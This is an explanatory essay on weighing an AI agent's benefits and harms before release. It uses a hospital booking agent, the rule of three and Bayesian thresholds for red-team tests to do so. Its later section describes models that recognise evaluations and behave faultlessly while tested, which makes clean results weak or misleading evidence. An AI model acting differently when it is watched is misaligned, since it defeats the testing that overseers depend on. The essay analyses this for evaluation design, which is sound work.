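# Measuring the Predictability, Explainability and Controllability of AI Systems for Risk-Benefit Decisions

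## The decision and the three properties

A release decision is the choice of whether to make an AI system available or put it to use, for whom, and under what conditions. Decision-makers weigh the system's probable benefits against its probable harms, usually before much of either has happened. How well they can do this depends on three properties of the system: predictability (how far people can anticipate its results), explainability (how far they can give true reasons for those results) and controllability (how far they can steer or stop the system). Researchers have ways of measuring each property, some much better than others.

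Suppose a hospital is considering an AI agent for its appointment line. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps. This one would look up free slots and book, move or cancel visits. Hospitals are making this choice now. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) describes phone agents that can schedule an appointment, take a repeat prescription request and answer a question about parking in a single call, day or night.

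*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the evidence a hospital might have. It reports tests of CareConnect, an appointment agent that runs on GPT-4o, a large language model (an AI model that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text). The agent uses eight tools to access the hospital's database. A filter of fixed word patterns checks each message first. If the message looks like an emergency or a request for medical advice, the system sends a prepared reply without passing the message to the model. CareConnect completed 624 of 680 synthetic scenarios (91.8%) and correctly handled 144 of the 150 safety cases among them. A booking cost 3.24 cents, compared with 75 cents for a receptionist.

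### Benefits, harms and the alternative

These numbers leave several questions open, including how much patients would benefit, although they seem to support release. A completed scenario means that the agent made the right database calls for an invented patient, whereas the hospital wants real patients to see doctors. In Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026), the company Sierra reported twice as many bookings but did not say how many women had the scan. A booked appointment may be in an inconvenient place, outside the patient's insurance, or useless until another office sends an order. Amazon's own figures have a similar limit. According to Kayser, the agents at UC San Diego Health cut about a minute from a four-minute call and freed some 630 staff hours a week, but the saving came from checking callers' identity, not from booking.

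There is less evidence on harm. Hasan and colleagues sort their 56 failures into conflicting requests (21), long conversations in which the model lost track of what had been said (18), ambiguous dates such as "next Friday" said on a Thursday (11) and rare cases (6). They don't count missed emergencies separately, though the hospital should worry about those most.

The decision also depends on the baseline, which is what would happen without the system. Here the baseline is a receptionist. Hasan and colleagues estimated the receptionist's success rate at 85% from industry sources rather than measuring it, so the agent's apparent lead of seven points means little. Even a measured baseline can mislead. *AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence* studied clinics that offer medicine to prevent HIV infection. People who interacted with an AI messaging tool kept 66.1%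 of their appointments, compared with 53.9% for people who did not, but those who interacted may well be those who would have come anyway. *Current status, challenges and future development of self-service appointment platforms*, a review of radiology booking in Chinese hospitals, calls the evidence on AI-assisted scheduling immature, partly because most of the predictive models it covers rest on past records from a single hospital.

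The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, defines risk in its glossary as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Exposure is the amount of use over which harms are counted, such as calls answered, miles driven or patients treated. Multiplying the rate of harm by exposure estimates the number of people harmed. If each call saves a minute, saving 630 hours a week implies about 38,000 calls. An error with a one in 10,000 chance per call would then happen about four times a week.

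A cost-benefit analysis compares all the gains and losses from a choice, usually in money. Suppose the hospital moves 10,000 booking calls a month to the agent and saves 72 cents on each, the difference between the two costs above. The benefit is $7,200 a month. Suppose also that ten of the callers describe an emergency, that receptionists miss 1% of such calls, and that the hospital values the harm of a missed one at $20,000 (all three numbers are invented). If the agent misses 4%, its failure rate across all the safety cases, it would miss 0.3 more emergencies a month than receptionists do. The expected extra harm is $6,000, which leaves a net benefit of $1,200 a month.

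But 150 cases is a small sample. With six failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8% because of sampling error alone.

| Share of emergencies the agent misses | Extra missed emergencies a month | Expected extra harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | $2,000 | +$5,200 |
| 4% | 0.3 | $6,000 | +$1,200 |
| 8% | 0.7 | $14,000 | −$6,800 |

The test results are therefore consistent with either a net benefit or a net harm, even assuming that real callers talk like synthetic ones.

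The $20,000 matters just as much. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, on synthetic healthcare episodes, some of which called for handing the case to a human. They counted a missed hand-over as five times as bad as an unnecessary one, and the largest model scored +0.375 per episode. When they raised the weight to ten, the same answers scored −0.125. Somebody has to choose the weight, because neither five nor ten is an estimate of clinical harm.

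A benefit-risk balance is a looser judgement of whether a product's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms for a stated use. It can keep benefits and harms in their own units, such as staff hours saved and emergencies missed. The hospital then does not have to put a price on a missed heart attack, but it still has to decide how many saved hours would justify one.

### Three properties that come apart

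Predictability is the extent to which people can anticipate a system's results, including its failures and harms, before they happen. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence (2023)* illustrates it with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average success, 62.5%. Car A fails on winding roads, car B fails in fog, and two others fail on some combination of both. The last two fail in no simple pattern. The owner of car A can look at the map and take the train if the road is winding, but the owner of one of the last two has no simple way to tell which trips will fail. Most tests report average success, which does not distinguish between these cars. Predictability also has formal measures, but a predictable system is not necessarily a good one, since a car that fails on every trip is perfectly predictable.

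Explainability is the extent to which people can give true and usable reasons for what a system does. A language model asked to explain its behaviour will give a fluent account, but that account may be unrelated to the actual cause. Even a true explanation may be unusable, because the cause may be a pattern across billions of numbers that no hospital manager could act on. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

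Controllability is the extent to which people can steer, correct or stop a system in time to affect the outcome. An off switch provides only part of this. ISO/IEC (2024), an international technical specification on controllability, also covers whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, and what resources that transfer takes.

A system can be predictable, explainable or controllable without having the other two properties. The owner of car A can predict a failure from the map alone, without examining the car's software. Similarly, the hospital's logs might show that the agent mishandles one in ten requests containing "next Friday" and almost no others. Staff could then take those calls themselves without knowing why the phrase causes trouble.

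Someone who reads a log afterwards can usually explain an error but can no longer control the outcome. An engineer may trace a missed appointment clearly and correctly to a misread date, but the patient has already missed it. Even a reason available at the time sometimes doesn't help. In the episodes that Zheng and colleagues wrote, the models' stated reasons often included the danger sign, but the models then continued with another question instead of handing the case over.

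Control may last only as long as someone is watching. A receptionist who listens in can take over a call that is going wrong, but these agents are sold partly on their ability to work after the receptionist has gone home. Even a person who is watching may leave an error uncorrected. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort.

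The usual remedy is to have the agent call for help. Amazon's agents, for instance, are meant to transfer urgent calls to staff. This makes human control depend on the agent's own judgement, which may be what has failed. The five models in Zheng and colleagues' test missed between 32% and 97% of the required hand-overs, even when instructed to look out for them, and their average stated confidence stayed between 0.83 and 0.95, hardly lower when they were wrong. These small models are far weaker than what a hospital would buy in late 2026, so the rates will not carry over, but human control will still depend on the agent's judgement. Fixed rules avoid this dependence but can miss cases that are worded differently. The rules that Zheng and colleagues added cut missed hand-overs to between 12% and 24%, but caught none of 30 paraphrases written to avoid their trigger phrases. CareConnect's emergency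 filter also relies on fixed patterns.

Each property affects the decision differently. Predictability narrows the estimate of harm. If the hospital could narrow its range from 2–8% to 3–4%, every value left would favour release. It could also release the agent for some calls but not others, as the owner of car A drives it on some roads but not others.

An explanation helps the hospital extrapolate to untested conditions. Suppose all six safety failures came from callers who described chest pain in words missing from the filter's list. The hospital should then expect more failures in a district with a different dialect, and fewer once it extends the list. If the cause is unknown, the 4% figure may apply only to the tested scenarios. A false explanation does more damage than none, because the hospital will extrapolate from it with confidence.

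Control limits the damage after something goes wrong. Suppose a nurse reads each transcript within ten minutes and calls back anyone who sounds ill, which cuts the expected harm of a missed emergency from $20,000 to $5,000. Even at a miss rate of 8%, the agent would then have a net benefit of $3,700 a month, before subtracting the nurse's pay.

### How vehicles and medicines reach the public

Vehicle regulation has long been separate from driver licensing. In the European Union, an authority approves each new type of vehicle before the maker may sell it. In the United States, the maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall later. An automated vehicle is both machine and driver, so standards for brakes and seat belts don't establish whether it drives safely. The obvious test is to compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers,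 but the result depends mostly on exposure and baseline. One proposed standard is a positive risk balance, meaning that the automated driver causes less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions.

A company needs permission to sell a new medicine. It tests the drug in people, in increasingly large phases, and in later phases usually assigns patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. Random assignment supplies the baseline that the HIV clinics lacked. The regulator then judges the balance of benefit and risk for a stated use, which specifies the condition, the patients and the dose. It does not require a full explanation of how the drug works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though nobody fully understands its mechanism. Trial results substitute for a known mechanism, but only for patients reasonably like those in the trials. After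 approval, the regulator continues to receive reports of side effects and can restrict or withdraw the drug.

### Systems without a stated use

Both procedures assume that someone can say what the product is for. This is possible for a single-purpose AI system (also called narrow AI), such as a program that plays chess or classifies animal species. A general-purpose AI system, however, can do many tasks that its maker did not list in advance. GPT-4o, for example, books appointments inside CareConnect and elsewhere writes code and drafts letters.

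The difficulty shows up in the arithmetic. Expected harm is a sum over uses:

expected harm = Σ (exposure × probability of harm per use × severity)

The sum has one term for a chess program, but nobody knows how many it has for a general-purpose model, and a single rare use with a very severe harm can outweigh all the rest. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that engineers normally test a product against a specification, and that no specification for these models covers everything people do with them.

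Testers can still sample the likely uses, but performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. They cite a study in which developers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Their evidence ends in late 2025, and AI systems have become much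 more capable since.

A hospital is better placed than the company that trained the model, because it can set the list of uses itself. CareConnect's eight tools and its filter roughly define such a list, which makes a general-purpose model close to a single-purpose product with a stated use. Callers can still say anything to the agent, although the list limits what it can do to the database.

Such lists also tend to grow. Kayser reports that Temple Health in Philadelphia began in June 2026 with agents that check callers' identity, and now plans to add prescription management, password resets and general information. Each addition is a separate release decision. A wrongly handled prescription can hurt someone in ways that a failed identity check cannot, and thousands of successful identity checks a week are poor evidence that the agents will handle prescriptions correctly.

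## How much evidence a release decision needs in theory

The hospital's 150 safety cases were too few to show whether the appointment agent would do more good than harm. The number needed depends on how much would be lost by releasing an unsafe agent and how much by holding back a safe one.

### The decision rule

Suppose the agent is either safe or unsafe, and the hospital puts the probability that it is unsafe at q. If the hospital releases the agent, its expected loss is q times the cost of releasing an unsafe system. If it waits, its expected loss is (1 − q) times the benefit that a safe agent would have brought in the meantime. The hospital should release the agent when the first loss is no larger than the second:

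q × cost of unsafe release ≤ (1 − q) × benefit lost by delay

Dividing both sides by (1 − q) and by the cost of unsafe release gives:

q / (1 − q) ≤ benefit lost by delay / cost of unsafe release

The left side is the odds that the agent is unsafe. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 20% means odds of 0.25. If L is the harm from an unsafe release divided by the benefit lost by delay, the hospital should release the agent once the odds are 1/L or lower.

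Test results change the odds by multiplication. Bayes' theorem gives the new odds as the prior odds (the odds before the test) times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the result if the agent is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if it is safe. A result therefore justifies release when:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

The right side is the evidence threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives this form of the threshold for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour.

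Suppose a three-month delay would cost the hospital $21,600 in savings, and an unsafe agent would do $2.16 million of harm before anyone withdrew it (the second figure is invented). The cost ratio is then 100, so starting from even odds, the hospital needs a test result that is 100 times as likely from a safe agent as from an unsafe one. That result would lower the probability that the agent is unsafe to just under 1%. If the agent saved twice as much money, a factor of 50 would be enough, and if it saved nothing, no test result could justify releasing it.

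The prior odds have as much influence as the costs. A hospital that starts from odds of 1 to 9, perhaps because similar agents have worked well elsewhere, needs a factor of only about 11. At odds of 1 to 100, the threshold is 1 and the rule permits release without testing. Whoever chooses the prior can therefore settle the release decision before testing starts, which is a good reason to write the prior down and defend it.

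The rule also simplifies the choice. The hospital could instead test for longer or release the agent for only some calls. A real agent's failure rate lies on a continuous scale, so someone has to decide which rates count as unsafe. That decision depends on harms and benefits too, unless a policy has already set a limit.

### When nothing has gone wrong

A system that never fails in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) popularised the rule of three, a quick way to work out how high that rate could be. If none of n patients has suffered an event, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

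Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain where the three comes from. If an event has probability p in each trial, n independent trials will all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

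Drug regulators use the rule when a suspected side effect has not appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Researchers can also use it in reverse to plan a study. They need about 3,000 subjects for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000, according to a BMJ blog post on drug harms (2017). The same arithmetic gives the number of miles an automated vehicle must drive without a crash.

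Under this rule, the hospital would need fairly few cases. With the costs in the previous section, the agent breaks even when it misses 4.6% of emergencies. About 65 cases without a miss would put the upper limit on the miss rate below that, and 150 would have put it at 2%. If the agent saved half as much, the break-even rate would fall to 2.8% and the hospital would need about 107 cases without a miss.

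An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate, however. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the known risk of the old one. A doctor who compared the two numbers would stay with the old agent, although the data contain no evidence that the new one is riskier. Winkler and colleagues instead started from a prior centred on the old agent's risk. After they included the data from the 167 patients, their estimate for the new agent was 0.022%, with a 95% limit of 0.11%.

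Their other example is one author's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she has the disorder is 1.8% using the rule of three's "cautious" upper limit for the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the authors' best estimate of that rate. The upper limit is not cautious here, because a higher false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. A hospital that summed the upper limits for ten kinds of harm would get a total well above any plausible worst case.

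### Clean results and failures as evidence

Kaur moves from upper limits to the decision rule by asking how much a clean result should change the odds. The paper favours skilled attack campaigns over fixed sets of test prompts. Security firms sell such campaigns, and Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, but the mathematics is simple enough to check by hand.

Take a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds, so that the threshold is 0.01. Suppose an unsafe system causes harm in 1 of 100 trials and a safe one in half as many, or 1 of 200. Each trial without harm has probability 0.99 if the system is unsafe and 0.995 if it is safe. The likelihood ratio for one clean trial is 0.99/0.995, or 0.99497, which is almost no evidence. For n clean trials it is 0.99497 multiplied by itself n times, and that has to reach 0.01:

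n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(0.99/0.995) = −4.60517 / −0.0050378 = 914.1

The tester therefore needs 915 clean trials. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives 92,097.

A system with the safe failure rate of 1 in 200 would fail four or five times in 915 trials on average, and would have only about a 1% chance of completing them all without a failure. The figures above therefore don't show how many trials a safe system would typically need. Each failure doubles the odds that the system is unsafe, and the tester needs about 138 more clean trials to cancel it. A system with the safe rate would need roughly 3,000 trials on average, with about 15 failures among them, before the evidence reached the threshold.

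| Harm rate if unsafe (half that if safe) | Clean trials needed, cost ratio 10 | Clean trials needed, cost ratio 100 | Average trials for a safe system, failures included, cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 | about 300,000 |

Raising the cost ratio tenfold only doubles the number of clean trials needed in this example, because the number depends on the ratio's logarithm. Making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the number by ten. Once the hospital has fixed the two rates it wants to tell apart, misjudging the dollar value of a disaster therefore changes the number of trials much less than misjudging its rarity by the same factor.

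The number of trials needed also depends on how far apart the two rates are, and it is hard to distinguish a rate from half that rate. If "safe" meant 1 in 1,000 and "unsafe" still meant 1 in 100, 509 clean trials would be enough.

Kaur compared these requirements with eight public test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. A clean result on AdvBench is strong evidence that a model does not cause harm as often as once in 100 prompts, but an unsafe model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts would still get a clean result 59% of the time.

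How much a single failure matters depends on how many failures the tester should have expected. The next table shows how each result on a 520-prompt test changes the odds that the model is unsafe, again assuming that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Harm rate if unsafe | No failures: odds multiplied by | One failure: odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
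| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the first row, an unsafe model should fail about five times and a safe one between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than expected from either model, so it is evidence of safety. In the last row, neither model is expected to fail, so a clean result is worth almost nothing, while one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe. For a test of this size, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the harm rate is about 1 in 750. A clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the harm is more common than that, and weaker if it is rarer.

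Kaur is right that a test run with no failures can be stronger evidence for safety than a run with one failure is against it, but this holds only at rates between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. At 1 in 100, the run with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the run with one, but both are evidence for safety.

A single failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the system is capable of the harm, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents were few compared with the number of times people had used the models without trouble, but trouble-free uses are weak evidence about a harm this rare.

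Testers need fewer trials if they search for failures instead of sampling passively. Suppose an expert team can break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Three separate failed campaigns bring it to 1/729, well below the threshold of 0.01. But if the team can break 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns leave the ratio at 0.13. Readers therefore need the team's success rates against both safe and unsafe models, but Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report even the rate against unsafe ones. The percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the team chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

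### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations treat the trials as independent. But test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording one template many times, and a model that handles one wording will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the tester needs about 1,740 prompts to get as much evidence as 915 independent prompts would give. The correction is approximate, but it certainly increases the number of prompts needed.

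The test inputs must also resemble real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives include very little snow. If snow appears in one test drive in 10,000, a run of 1,000 drives will probably include none, yet an owner in a snowy region drives through it on nearly every trip. Srivastava proves that any risk estimate based on passive sampling has a minimum error, which depends on the chance that the sample misses such a condition altogether. Better statistics can't reduce that minimum, because a car that is safe in snow and one that isn't produce identical results in tests without snow.

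Some evidence suggests that the usual test sets have this problem. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users of chat models. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This doesn't show that they differ from the real attacks their designers wanted to imitate, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks to compare them with. The hospital has an easier task because it can draw its test cases at random from recordings of its own calls, although it will have to do so again when it adds a service or district.

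The scorer, whether a person or a program, also has to detect harm when it happens. If it catches half of the harmful outputs, the rates it reports are half the true ones, and the number of clean trials needed rises from 915 to 1,836. If it flags safe and harmful outputs equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every result and no number of trials will help. Such a scorer can still appear to work. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes release checks for systems that look up documents before answering. A cheap AI judge in these checks returned well-formed verdicts with plausible explanations, but distinguished good answers from bad ones barely better than chance. The developers discovered this only when they tested it on answers of known quality. Medical reviewers face the same difficulty with reports that a drug had no serious side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*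 advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for such effects.

The assumption most peculiar to AI is that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a language model may recognise that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier work in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. The effects of recognising a test on behaviour vary in size and direction between models, and in some open-weight models they are small. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims from standard tests can mislead unless they specify which form of this awareness the researchers measured.

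Recognition changes the inference differently depending on whether it affects single prompts or the whole test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising each test prompt, independently of the others, and behaves well when it does. It then fails half as often in the test as it would in real use. This has the same effect as a scorer that misses half the harm, and the tester can compensate by doubling the number of trials.

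Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model recognises the entire evaluation and behaves faultlessly throughout. An unsafe model then has at least a 20% chance of a clean result, however long the test is. The likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2, and from even odds the probability that the model is unsafe can't fall below about 17%. A clean result can't meet a threshold of 0.01 unless the chance of recognition is under 1%. Kaur similarly argues that if the model adopts a single strategy for the whole test, further results from that test add little information.

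A perfect score may even be evidence that a model is unsafe. In the example with 915 trials, a safe model had only a 1% chance of a perfect score. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of getting one by recognizing the test, a perfect score multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by about 20, which raises a probability of 50% to about 95%. More prompts of the same kind will not solve this problem, so evaluators need a different kind of evidence, such as unannounced checks during real use or examination of the model's internal workings.

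### Is capable AI unpredictable in principle?

Some researchers argue that no amount of evidence could be enough, because the behaviour of a sufficiently capable AI system is impossible to predict. Their main argument comes from computability theory. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies this result to AI using a program that first runs another program to its end and then harms someone. It is harmful exactly when the other program stops. A procedure that could identify every harmful program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to any non-trivial property of what a program does.

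Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks even numbers one after another, starting from 4, and does something forbidden only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying this program as safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists and which mathematicians have not proved. Pérez-Acle shows that anyone who watches long enough will catch a program that breaks a prohibition, but no checkable set of rules can certify every program that never breaks one.

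Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, bases his argument on intelligence instead. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any human, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition. He repeats this proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as part of a wider argument that people will be unable to control such systems. More recently, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a similar conclusion about unpredictability from Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

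Yampolskiy's proof rules out only the prediction of every decision a system makes, which is much less than the title of his paper suggests. A person could predict most of a system's decisions, or only the dangerous ones, without being as smart as the system. He concedes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. In one of his own examples, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, though people can still make it safer.

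A release decision doesn't require complete prediction. The hospital needs to know how often the agent will miss an emergency among the hospital's own callers, and whether that rate is below 4.6%. It can estimate the rate from a sample without knowing which calls will go wrong, just as the 915-trial calculation doesn't predict the result of any particular trial.

The undecidability results also concern arbitrary programs with unlimited time. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build systems that are certain to stop, because people can then check their properties in principle. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that if a system always stops and its input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can run all 2ᴸ possible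 inputs. For L = 300, that is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so running them all is not feasible in practice. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that checking a fixed, finite system is possible in theory but takes an impractical amount of computation in the worst case.

Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is to check each output before it leaves the system and replace any bad one with a harmless default. The hospital's emergency filter does much the same with incoming messages. The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge that decides which outputs are bad, so the problem of the scorer remains.

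Engineers can also accept only programs of a kind they know how to check. For example, the eBPF verifier checks small programs before they run in the core of an operating system and rejects any it cannot prove safe, including some harmless ones. Restricting CareConnect to eight tools is a looser version of the same idea.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the theoretical obstacle matters in practice. He generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and watched each for a limited number of steps. Watching for 64 steps missed only two of the unsafe programs he could classify, and watching for 128 missed none. He then wrote programs that predicted the checker's verdict on themselves and did the opposite. Every checker that took a shortcut failed against the program written to defeat it. Random programs are very unlike AI agents, so the percentages don't carry over,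 but the contrast shows that the impossibility results matter in practice when something is working to defeat the test.

A failure rate from a random sample of the hospital's calls is a reasonable guide to the next month, because callers don't choose their words to get past an emergency filter. A company that releases a general-purpose model to the public can't rely on a random sample in the same way, because attackers will search for the one prompt in a million that works and can then reuse it as often as they like.

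## Experiments on predicting an AI system's results

If the hospital could predict which calls its agent would fail, and not only how often it fails, staff could take those calls themselves and the same agent would do less harm. Researchers have tested forecasts from a second model trained on the system's past results and forecasts based on the system's own stated confidence. They have also measured how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task, because that variation limits how good any forecast can be.

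### Scoring a forecast

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed on a given task, not what the system will write or do. The hospital's assessor might take a few facts about a request, such as its length and whether it mentions two dates, and return the probability that the agent will book the right appointment.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 900 right. One assessor gives every request a 90% chance of success. It has perfect calibration, meaning its stated confidence matches the actual success rate, but it doesn't help the hospital choose which requests to hand to staff. A second assessor gives 800 requests a 98% chance, and 784 of them succeed. It gives the other 200 a 58% chance, and 116 succeed. This assessor is also perfectly calibrated, but it has better discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. By taking the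 200 doubtful requests, staff could prevent up to 84 of the 100 failures.

To measure calibration, researchers usually group forecasts of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfect forecaster has a calibration error of 0. The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The first assessor scores 0.5 and the second 0.86.

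The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The first assessor scores 0.090 and the second 0.064.

### The formal definition

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses such scores to define how unpredictable a system is:

unpredictability = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

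Here s is the AI system, i is the task and u is the user. V is the result of interest, such as success, safety or response time, and v is its actual value. The assessor p̂ forecasts V from facts about the task, system and user. S is a scoring rule, such as the Brier score, that gives the best expected score to the true probabilities. F_b is the set of assessors within a budget b, which may limit their computing power, training data or the number of facts they can use. Unpredictability is the average score of the best assessor in that set.

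The budget matters because a pattern may look like chance until someone applies a better method. Among the six imaginary self-driving cars, car A can be predicted from one fact about the road, but predicting others takes two facts or a more complex formula. A system is therefore predictable only relative to the information and means of whoever is predicting it. The hospital's budget is what it can find out before it passes a call to the agent.

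Some uncertainty remains no matter how many resources go into prediction. The *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* preprint gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is 0.7, and its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More data can't improve that score, because the remaining error comes from the coin's randomness rather than from a lack of knowledge.

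The definition also leads to a rule for partial release that limits use of the system to its validity envelope. The envelope is the largest set of conditions in which the system succeeds at least as often as required and the assessor's error stays below a chosen limit.

### Why a weaker system can be more predictable

If a company sorts complaints into five departments and 15% of them belong to department 4, a program that sends every complaint to department 4 is right 15% of the time. Anyone who can recognise a department 4 complaint can predict when it will be right. A program that picks a department at random is right 20% of the time, but nobody can predict when. The best possible Brier score for predicting whether the random program is right is 0.16. For the constant program, it is at most 0.13, and close to 0 if department 4 complaints are easy to recognise.

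This example comes from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, but the paper's figures for it are wrong. The paper defines predictability here as the share of results that the best predictor gets right, and it gives 0.70 for the constant program and 0.20 for the random one. Both figures are too low, because a predictor that always expected failure would be right 85% of the time for the constant program and 80% for the random one. The constant program is still the more predictable of the two.

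A far more useful program can be less predictable than either. If it sorts 70% of complaints correctly and its errors are random, the best possible Brier score for predicting whether it will be correct is 0.21, the same as for the biased coin. A buyer therefore has to weigh predictability against performance.

In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents search a simulated arena for rewards, the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than the entry Juohmaru but much less predictable. The results also showed that an assessor may need only a few facts to make good forecasts. Forecasts based on the average of all agents had a Brier score of 0.248, and using each agent's own average improved this to 0.176. Adding only the size, distance and position of the reward improved it to 0.154, while using every recorded feature of the task improved it to 0.148.

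Even a modest assessor can raise the success rate on the tasks a system attempts. In an experiment with four versions of GPT-3, an early language model, researchers trained an assessor to predict failures at reformatting data. Rejecting every task with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the success rate from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on those that remained. The models' own confidence was a slightly better predictor, with a Brier score of 0.096 for the largest model compared with the assessor's 0.125. But that confidence is available only after a model has attempted the task, whereas the assessor can be used to reject the task beforehand.

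### Scales that apply to any task

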